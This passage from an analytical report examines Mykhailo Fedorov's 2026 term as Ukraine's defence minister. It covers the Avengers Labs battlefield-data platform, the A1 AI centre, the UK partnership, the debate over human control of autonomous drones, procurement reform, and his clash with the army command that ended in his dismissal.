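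Before Avengers Labs, Brave1 and Palantir had set up a similar channel, the Brave1 Dataroom, where companies train and test models. Macaulay saw Avengers Labs as a move from historical data and a single supplier to constantly updated data and many developers.

Foreign access took longer than the March announcement suggested. About 20 companies had expressed interest by May, when Kramer reported that the ministry had opened the data to firms from allied countries in April. But the ministry did not announce access for Ukrainian companies until 10 August, nearly four weeks after Fedorov's dismissal, when it said the first of them had signed licences. Britain became the first foreign partner two weeks later. Fedorov created the platform and its rules, but any weapon developed with it will appear under his successors.

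### The A1 Defence AI Centre

Fedorov launched a second institution, the A1 Defence AI Centre, on 17 March, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use* (2026). The British government supported the launch. A1's tasks were to analyse combat data, forecast enemy actions, develop autonomous systems and create new tools for command and control. It was the first of several planned centres, and the others would cover drones, artillery and strikes at different ranges, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence*.

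A1's leaders came from Fedorov's old ministry, where Tsvok had been chief AI officer and Dmytro Ovcharenko chief technology officer for AI. Both had worked on Diia.AI, an AI product for public services. At A1 they began with data processing, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defense AI Center “A1”*. Fedorov also wanted drones and ground robots that could work without satellite navigation and under jamming, linked in one network and fighting "with minimal human involvement", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*. A1 was to be what Tsvok called a "bureaucracy killer" as well, reducing paperwork in procurement, audits and personnel management.

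Three months after the launch, Tsvok told LB.ua that it was too early to disclose exactly what A1 was working on. He wanted to judge AI by how much it helped to reach 50,000 Russian casualties a month, and by whether it made strikes faster and more accurate. Asked how he would measure this, he said A1 was still working it out with army units. That is understandable for a new centre, but Fedorov had promised to measure the effectiveness of everything, and in June the effect of his AI programme at the front was still unknown.

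### The agreement with Britain

On 24 August 2026 Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. It made Britain the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, and engineers and military specialists from both countries were to work together on national security problems.

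One of the first projects uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect people approaching. Its first trial was due at a British defence site, to protect it from protesters and hostile intelligence gathering, and airports, prisons and railways might follow. In the second project, the two countries are exploring low-power AI chips for future drones and robots. The British companies Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral are involved. Neither project has much to do with drones at the front. The sensor project mainly helps Britain, and Ukraine could gain from better chips only after years of development.

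British forces may want the data for more than guarding bases. On 27 August a defence source confirmed that Britain was considering it "for decision support and target identification functions", according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report in the defence publication Janes.

### What the data is worth to Ukraine

When he was still digital minister, Fedorov already saw the data as something to trade. He argued that Ukraine had no large AI models of its own and no cloud computing on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's, but had battlefield data it could "offer the world", according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules*.

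Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) developed this into a general argument in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, published by the American legal and security site Lawfare. The United States and China dominate advanced AI, they wrote, so other countries need to control something that the two powers cannot easily replace. Ukraine has cheap, combat-tested drones and the footage they produce. The terms of access matter as much as the data, because a partner that was simply given the videos would have no further reason to deal with Ukraine. The footage stays with the ministry and the war keeps adding to it, so if a partner leaves, its models will go out of date.

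Steckler and Winter-Levy also recognised limits. Ukraine depends too heavily on its allies to credibly threaten to cut them off. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, artificial training data is improving, and battlefield data loses value as wars change. They did not expect these limits to matter much soon, because American and Israeli data comes largely from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents. The British agreement fits their argument, though Britain was already a close ally and might have offered similar help without the data.

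CSIS found that drone recognition models need constant updates from real combat because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A model trained on this war may therefore do badly in another one, with different terrain and equipment. Even within Ukraine, one model does not suit every task. Jack, another National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed at long range and following a quadcopter at 200 metres each needed separate training. Ukrainian data would therefore give a country such as Britain a good starting point for a model, but Britain would still need to test the model where its forces expect to fight.

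A leak could do Ukraine more direct harm. Walrus warned that footage could reveal where units operate, their tactics and how they select targets. Keeping the raw files on the ministry's platform reduces this danger but does not protect the finished models, which leave the platform to be installed in weapons. If Russia captured a drone intact, Russian engineers could test what the model recognises and look for ways to fool it.

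Ukraine also risks depending on the companies it invites in. According to The Insider, it has effectively become Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI in modern combat. Steckler and Winter-Levy pointed out that a foreign supplier can switch off access to its AI at will, whereas a country can store imported oil or weapons. Ukraine has some protection because partners must give it the models they train on Avengers Labs, which it can keep using if they leave. This does not help with software that a foreign company runs itself.

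### Human control over lethal decisions

Fedorov argued for autonomy mainly as a way to save soldiers' lives and keep up with Russia. In May he told Kramer that autonomous weapons were "the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that had them would be safe. He thought machines would eventually do all the fighting and people would leave the front. When Kramer raised the opposition of human rights groups, Fedorov replied that "the risks are not as high as you think".

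His aides added that the technology focused mostly on identifying equipment, not soldiers. However, infantry is one of the categories in Avengers Labs, and Kramer reported that the footage shows how people run or hide as a drone approaches.

Jamming is a better argument for letting a weapon choose its own target than saving soldiers' lives, because drones and robots controlled by a person in a safe place also save lives. Steckler and Winter-Levy attributed most failed drone missions to the radio link between drone and pilot. With last-phase guidance, a pilot can approve the target before the link fails. If a drone searches for targets without a link, people can only decide before launch where it may search and what it may attack.

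Official statements leave some doubt about how much autonomy Ukraine allows in targeting. The ministry's account of the guidance tests said that a human still makes the decision to strike, and Small Wars Journal reported that Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Yet in August the ministry said that one of the most common uses of models trained on its data was a system that enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This could mean reporting the target or attacking it. Kramer's July article also did not explain how the test strikes in Crimea fitted the rules.

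Tsvok came closer than Fedorov to naming a limit on when weapons may fire on their own. He told LB.ua that a gun turret could do so if the enemy was coming from a known direction and the operators were certain that no friendly troops were in the area. If civilians might be there, he said, the risk was harder to manage. For now, he preferred AI to recommend and a person to decide. In his January speech and his interviews of May, June and July, Fedorov did not identify any target, place or level of risk for which a person must always approve the strike.

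Fedorov had not proposed a legal limit on military AI either. In 2024 his digital ministry published a White Paper on regulating AI, and he noted in the introduction that its rules would not apply to the military, according to Mezha's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the White Paper* (2024). The European Union's AI Act also exempts defence. Ukraine's reasoning was that restrictions would put it at a disadvantage against Russia, and the exemption left international humanitarian law as the only limit, according to the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence*. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

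Critics doubt that general law is enough. The Red Cross wants people to keep a role in judging who can lawfully be killed. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, has called AI a "fragile technology" and warned of catastrophic results if nobody is clearly responsible for an autonomous strike. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University sees a growing risk of errors and accidental escalation as machines take over more of the targeting. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) feared that battlefield incentives would push humans out of targeting completely.

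Russia is adding to that pressure. In August 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainians, Semafor reported (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). It ran on a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can find through resellers. Because such parts are so easy to obtain, Ukraine could not keep these weapons off the battlefield by choosing not to use them, though its choice would still affect how many people they killed by mistake.

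Fedorov has continued to promote these weapons since leaving office. By the end of August he was looking for American investors in a fund for AI-equipped drones and missiles, according to the OECD's *Former Ukrainian Minister Seeks US Investment for AI Military Technologies* (2026). *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that he launched an "Army of Robots" in September to put machines into the deadliest jobs at the front.

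## Procurement reform, the dispute with the army command and the dismissal

### The audit

Fedorov had to pay for more drones, AI and higher wages out of a budget 300 billion hryvnias smaller than the year before. He had promised parliament an audit and called it his first task, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov, if appointed Defense Minister, will conduct an audit of ministry* (2026). The audit would also cover the armed forces and look for money that could go to soldiers, according to UNN's *Fedorov announced a deep audit of the Ministry of Defense*.

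The ministry later said the audit had freed about 60 billion hryvnias, a fifth of that shortfall, and that it would spend the money on pay and new contracts. According to the ministry's *First phase of the Defence Forces of Ukraine transformation*, officials reviewed every category of spending, scored all brigades against 160 criteria and built a system that records each combat loss and its cause.

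Press reports in July gave a much larger figure. The Economist wrote that the audit had revealed 300 billion hryvnias of overspending, according to prm.ua's *Revealed overspending of 300 billion hryvnias* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s reformist defense Minister is out after six months* gives the sum as $7.2 billion. But Fedorov had already used the 300 billion figure in January, before any audit, for the drop in his budget. The Economist may well have confused this inherited gap with overspending found by the audit, so 60 billion is the safer figure for what the audit achieved.

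Fedorov also investigated his own staff. In June he said that there had been "entire clans" in the ministry and that some employees had passed information from internal meetings to companies, according to UNITED24 Media's *I'll Make Sure You End Up Behind Bars*. The ministry offered polygraph tests to people whose names had come up in connection with procurement, and some refused and left.

Official auditors had also found serious problems in the system Fedorov inherited, which matters because a minister gains by describing the system he inherited as corrupt. Hromadske's *Secret audits show Ukraine lost $1.2 billion to fraud, waste* reports that The New York Times obtained classified government audits that put losses from fraud, waste and mismanagement at about $1.2 billion in 2024. *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026), by the state auditor,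 the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, reports breaches of the law involving almost 350 billion hryvnias. That total is not a measure of theft, because a breach does not always cost the state money.

### Tenders and the companies that opposed them

Traditionally, the General Staff decided what the army needed and the Defence Procurement Agency bought it. According to the OSW analysis *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), some companies used informal contacts to sell overpriced or substandard products. From March, the General Staff could set only a drone's technical requirements, not its model or manufacturer.

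In May the agency signed its largest artillery contract ever, for long-range 155mm shells, with six manufacturers that had competed for the order. The ministry reported a saving of more than 16 per cent, and Fedorov later spoke of 16 to 20 per cent, or about $100 million. Those figures imply a starting price of $500 million to $625 million for the whole order. The ministry published no unit price from before or after the competition, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's defense minister explained how the country buys weapons*. If officials had set the starting price too high, the real saving was smaller than reported.

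On 16 July, the day after his dismissal, Fedorov said that five companies had won the tender and a sixth had joined late. By his account, the sixth company had campaigned publicly against competitive bidding, and law enforcement had searched it. It cut its price by $1,000 a shell once it realised the tender would go ahead. Fedorov also described a proposed contract with a markup of 200 to 300 per cent, and said private companies had placed their own people as heads of ministry departments.

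Other suppliers lost orders because the army did not need what they made. Fedorov admitted to "breaking some companies’ business strategies" but asked how he could justify buying shells already in surplus when other types were short, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Ukraine's defense minister walked into Zelensky corruption buzzsaw*. The firms therefore had commercial reasons to object. Fedorov did not name the firms, so outsiders cannot check his account and the firms have no specific accusation to answer.

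The reform relied less on open tenders than the talk about them suggested. Fedorov said that only a fifth of drone purchases went through tenders, and that the rest went to the manufacturers that ranked highest on battlefield data. StateWatch, a think tank that monitors defence contracts, examined 99 tenders from March and found an average of 1.6 bidders per tender, though drone tenders attracted more. The Logistics Forces, the army's supply command, objected that announcing a tender or signing a contract does not get equipment to units, and cited grenade launcher rounds made in 1984 as an example.

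Fedorov had also inherited weak oversight of procurement. NATO had advised Ukraine to keep two procurement agencies during the war, one for weapons and one for everything else, and to give them independent supervisory boards. Rustem Umerov, the defence minister before Shmyhal, narrowed the powers of the weapons agency's board. Shmyhal then merged the agencies from 1 January 2026. More than 90 per cent of arms spending is classified, partly because Russia could use suppliers' addresses to find them. *How Mykhailo Fedorov Is Reshaping the Ministry of Defence*, by the anti-corruption watchdog NAKO, lists limited public oversight among the main risks of the reform.

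### The priorities of 21 May

On 21 May Fedorov told journalists that in the coming months the ministry would change recruitment and conditions of service, with fixed terms, a rotation system and measures to reduce absence without leave. It would also move procurement to tenders over the summer and guarantee each brigade a minimum supply of drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence minister names three priorities for coming months*. LB.ua's *Defence Ministry to introduce tender-based procurement procedures this summer, Fedorov says* also lists anti-corruption reforms in weapons research and quality control.

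By mid-July Fedorov had made the most progress on fixed terms of service, with new contracts running for six to 24 months. Infantry would earn an average of 300,000 hryvnias a month, and assault troops up to 460,000 (just over $10,000). The first payments under the new rules were due by 20 July, according to *Ministry of Defence Explains New Military Contract System and Motivational Payments*, a notice republished by NURE, a Kharkiv university. Fedorov had lost his post five days earlier.

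The change left many soldiers without an end date for their service. Those who declined a new contract would serve until demobilisation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Soldiers who decline new contracts will keep serving until demobilization*. The ministry planned to start discharging some of those who had served since 2022 or earlier only in late 2026, if conditions at the front allowed.

The ministry had already bought shells and thousands of pickups, buggies and quad bikes by tender. Bidding for a second shell order closed on 7 July, and bidding in a drone tender had also closed. The guaranteed drone supply was due to begin that month.

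Recruitment and mobilisation had changed least. The ministry had left them to a later phase of its plan, so the General Staff resistance that Fedorov blamed cannot fully explain why the reforms were unfinished.

### The argument over who runs the army

Fedorov's case against the command began with the brigade audit. According to RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*, his team concluded that about a sixth of Ukraine's 120 brigades performed badly, largely because of poor leadership. He wanted to merge these brigades and move their soldiers to better-led units that were short of people. He also wanted each army corps to command adjacent brigades so that it could pool its forces and relieve tired troops. The armed forces' inspector general had recommended rotation in less than 40 days, but some soldiers stayed in the combat area for up to 200.

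Syrskyi then did largely the opposite of what the ministry asked. He created three more brigades when it wanted fewer, and sent parts of several of the best units to opposite ends of the front when it wanted compact corps. When the ministry tried to strengthen technically innovative units, the command gave priority for new personnel to the 425 Assault Regiment, which kept making infantry attacks with heavy losses and faced accusations of abusing its own soldiers. RUSI treats this as the point when the rift became irreconcilable.

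Syrskyi believed he was protecting the chain of command from a ministry that should have concentrated on procurement but was trying to direct individual units, bypassing the General Staff. His argument was strong, since the position of a corps at the front is hard to treat as a question of supply. Fedorov replied, in effect, that procurement and command could not be separated when new weapons and tactics came from the units doing the fighting.

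The general's published reply appears in Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s military shake-up is really a fight over how to win*. He took credit for creating the Unmanned Systems Forces, a military branch for drones, and for choosing its commander. He argued that drones alone could not win the war and had to work with infantry, artillery and engineers. He said he had fought abuses at the recruitment centres, but that the ministry drafted reforms and parliament approved them.

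His most damaging charge was that Fedorov had increased drone deliveries by spending money meant for soldiers' pay in the second half of the year. Fedorov said in his farewell list that he moved money forward from year-end allowances to buy drones, which partly supports the charge, but he did not say the money was for pay. On 1 September the new prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, announced an audit of the ministry's needs and promised it 70 billion hryvnias saved elsewhere, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's PM announces major audit of Defense Ministry needs*. This is consistent with a shortage later in the year but does not show what caused it.

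Fedorov wanted to judge operations exclusively on data from DELTA and similar systems, but other critics said the algorithms did not account for battlefield realities, Nieczypor wrote. *Radical reformer but hated by the military* (Aris, 2026) reports that some generals compared him to Robert McNamara, the former Ford executive who tried to manage the Vietnam War with statistics, and that one asked whether anyone would board a plane flown by a shopkeeper.

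Others besides Syrskyi's allies shared these doubts. Budanov, by then the president's chief of staff, said in May that drones were a support and not the main weapon. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief and Syrskyi's longtime rival, said the plan went beyond common sense and that the real problem was that mounting an offensive was impossible. Meduza took a similar view, that the strikes had raised Russia's costs but only Ukrainian success on the ground was likely to change Vladimir Putin's mind. Fedorov had said little about how to achieve such success beyond proposing drone assault troops.

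### From the government's fall to Syrskyi's removal

In June Syrskyi said that he and Fedorov had "absolutely no conflict", but Fedorov had asked Zelenskyy to dismiss Syrskyi and Andrii Hnatov, the chief of the General Staff. Zelenskyy refused to fire Syrskyi, and Fedorov said the army then began to block the ministry's initiatives. On 7 July Zelenskyy went to the NATO summit in Ankara without Fedorov.

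On 14 July parliament accepted Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko's resignation, which automatically ended the whole cabinet's term, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s defense minister stopped rubber-stamping the General Staff’s requests* (2026). The next day, after meeting military leaders, Zelenskyy announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government. Formally, the president declined to renominate him, although most reports called it a dismissal.

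Zelenskyy explained his decision to deputies from his party at a closed meeting. According to participants, he said that the two men lived in "two completely different worlds" and that Fedorov refused to buy weapons the military had asked for. He said he could not let the ministry and the General Staff fight each other during a war. He also complained that Fedorov had not delivered the promised mobilisation reform. He said he would ideally replace both men but could not do so at the same time.

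On 16 July, he said publicly that he had wanted unity, and he accepted part of the blame for failing to achieve it, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle*. Fedorov told journalists the same day that Syrskyi had worked out how to divide the country instead of how to defeat Russia. Struck-Feshchenko's *Syrsky Answers Fedorov’s Criticism, Calls for Focus on Winning the War* (2026) reports that Syrskyi called for unity and a focus on winning the war.

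Protests began in 17 cities that day. Although Nieczypor put the total turnout at only several thousand, the Irish Times article *Zelenskiy’s government plunged into turmoil by defence minister’s firing* (2026) ranked the protests among the biggest displays of wartime dissent. One sign read "They removed the auditor, not the thieves." Yelizarov, whom Fedorov had brought into the Air Force, resigned. The protesters soon made Syrskyi's removal their main demand.

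Zelenskyy gave way on 21 July and replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi, a 43-year-old general whom Meduza describes as loosely aligned with Fedorov's camp. The next day he replaced Hnatov with Ihor Skybiuk. Fedorov had wanted both Syrskyi and Hnatov removed, and both were gone within a week of his own dismissal. Drapatyi had written on 16 July that the army's transformation had to continue regardless of who the ministers were. In 2025 he had led the attack that drove Russian troops from the centre of Kupiansk, but he took forces from the Vovchansk area to do it, and Ukraine later lost Vovchansk.

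Zelenskyy first considered Ihor Klymenko, the interior minister, for defence minister, but Klymenko reportedly declined. Yevhenii Khmara took over as acting minister on 20 July. He had commanded Alpha, the special forces of Ukraine's security service, and overseen the service's long-range operations, according to Orlova's *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry* (2026). Parliament confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes, 35 more than Fedorov had received. Khmara told deputies that he had left military service and was now a civilian, as the law requires, according to Lrytas' *Ukrainos valdžioje* (2026).

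### Why Zelenskyy removed him

The breakdown in Fedorov's relationship with Syrskyi is the best-documented cause of his dismissal. Zelenskyy and Fedorov both described it in public, and RUSI lists the orders over which the two sides clashed. Only the General Staff denied any dispute. The breakdown explains why one of the two men had to go, but not why Zelenskyy chose to dismiss Fedorov. Zelenskyy wanted the next minister to continue Fedorov's reforms, so he had not simply taken the general's side on policy. He replaced both men within a week, once protests made it politically difficult to keep Syrskyi.

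Many analysts think Zelenskyy was removing a popular rival. They point to other capable officials he had moved aside, including Zaluzhnyi, whom he dismissed in 2024 and sent to London as ambassador. Fedorov's popularity was rising, but accounts differ on whether he had overtaken Zelenskyy. Nieczypor wrote that a June poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology placed Fedorov ahead, with 50 per cent of respondents trusting him and 21 per cent distrusting him. Chatham House, citing the same institute, also gives Fedorov 50 per cent but puts Zelenskyy at 61 to 62. These accounts could both be right if the ranking Nieczypor reported subtracts distrust from trust. Fedorov would then score 29 points, and Zelenskyy would score lower if more than about a third of respondents distrusted him.

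The polls show only that Zelenskyy had a motive. Fedorov had never publicly said he wanted the presidency. According to Aris, Ukrainska Pravda also reported that Zelenskyy had offered to make Fedorov prime minister and that Fedorov had refused. If so, Zelenskyy was willing to give him a more senior job, though perhaps one in which he would have shared the blame for the government's failures.

Jarábik (2026) broadens this explanation in *Control Above Reform*, arguing that Zelenskyy wanted ministers who carried out policy and had no political following of their own. Changes at the security service and the police in the same weeks support this view, as does the choice of Koretskyi, who owed his position to the president.

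The claim that arms companies and officials caused Fedorov's dismissal rests mostly on unnamed sources. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that he had repeatedly blocked attempts to steer contracts to favoured firms. Nieczypor considered resistance to Fedorov's procurement reforms the main cause. Fedorov had complained of company influence in June, before he was dismissed, so he did not invent the claim afterwards. Two large tenders were also under way at the time, which is consistent with the claim. But no published evidence shows that a company or official persuaded Zelenskyy to dismiss him. The political analyst Volodymyr Fesenko thought there had been a trigger "which we still do not fully understand".

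Most likely, the dispute forced Zelenskyy to choose between Fedorov and the army command, and Fedorov's popularity and his enemies in procurement made him easier to dismiss. Zelenskyy seems to have misjudged how the public would see that choice.

### What observers made of the six months

The Financial Times called Fedorov probably the most successful defence minister of the war. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said the dismissal had surprised him and that he and Fedorov had achieved a great deal together. Meduza reported that Russian pro-war bloggers were pleased to see Fedorov go. The Kremlin said it made no difference who held the post.

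Small Wars Journal reported that some critics called his reforms a rebranding of existing work. The criticism has some merit, since ePoints and Brave1 dated from his previous job. Jarábik argued that drones had not solved Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, that they depended on Chinese components and that Russian troops were still advancing along much of the front. Professional contracts and foreign recruits might help in time, but the army needed infantry immediately.

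### Khmara's ministry and Fedorov's life outside it

Khmara kept at least part of the service reform. On 31 July, while he was acting minister, the army let soldiers returning from unauthorised absence choose from more than 70 units, according to *Number of units available for return after AWOL expanded* (2026), a notice from one of the Ground Forces' recruitment centres. His ministry also went ahead with Avengers Labs. It is less clear what became of the second shell tender and the drone tender, or whether the ministry still bases most drone purchases on battlefield data. The plan to merge weak brigades depended more on Drapatyi than on Khmara.

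Fedorov turned down other government posts, mostly in military technology, and said he would return only as defence minister. On 18 August, the day before Khmara's confirmation, he called for wartime elections, according to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026). Ukraine bars elections under martial law, and the government had largely rejected the idea when Russia and the United States raised it.

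Four days later he said that hundreds of people around the defence ministry had grown used to making money from the state budget (Basmat, 2026, *Fedorov decries corruption in Defense Ministry, doubles down on calls for elections*). He again gave no names, and said Ukrainians would learn them from law enforcement and the press. On 28 August he announced that he would advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, on innovation while continuing to work on projects in Ukraine (Sukhov, 2026, *Ukrainian ex-Defense Minister Fedorov becomes adviser to Italian official*). Asked whether he would run for president, he said he might support someone else, act independently or go no further in politics.
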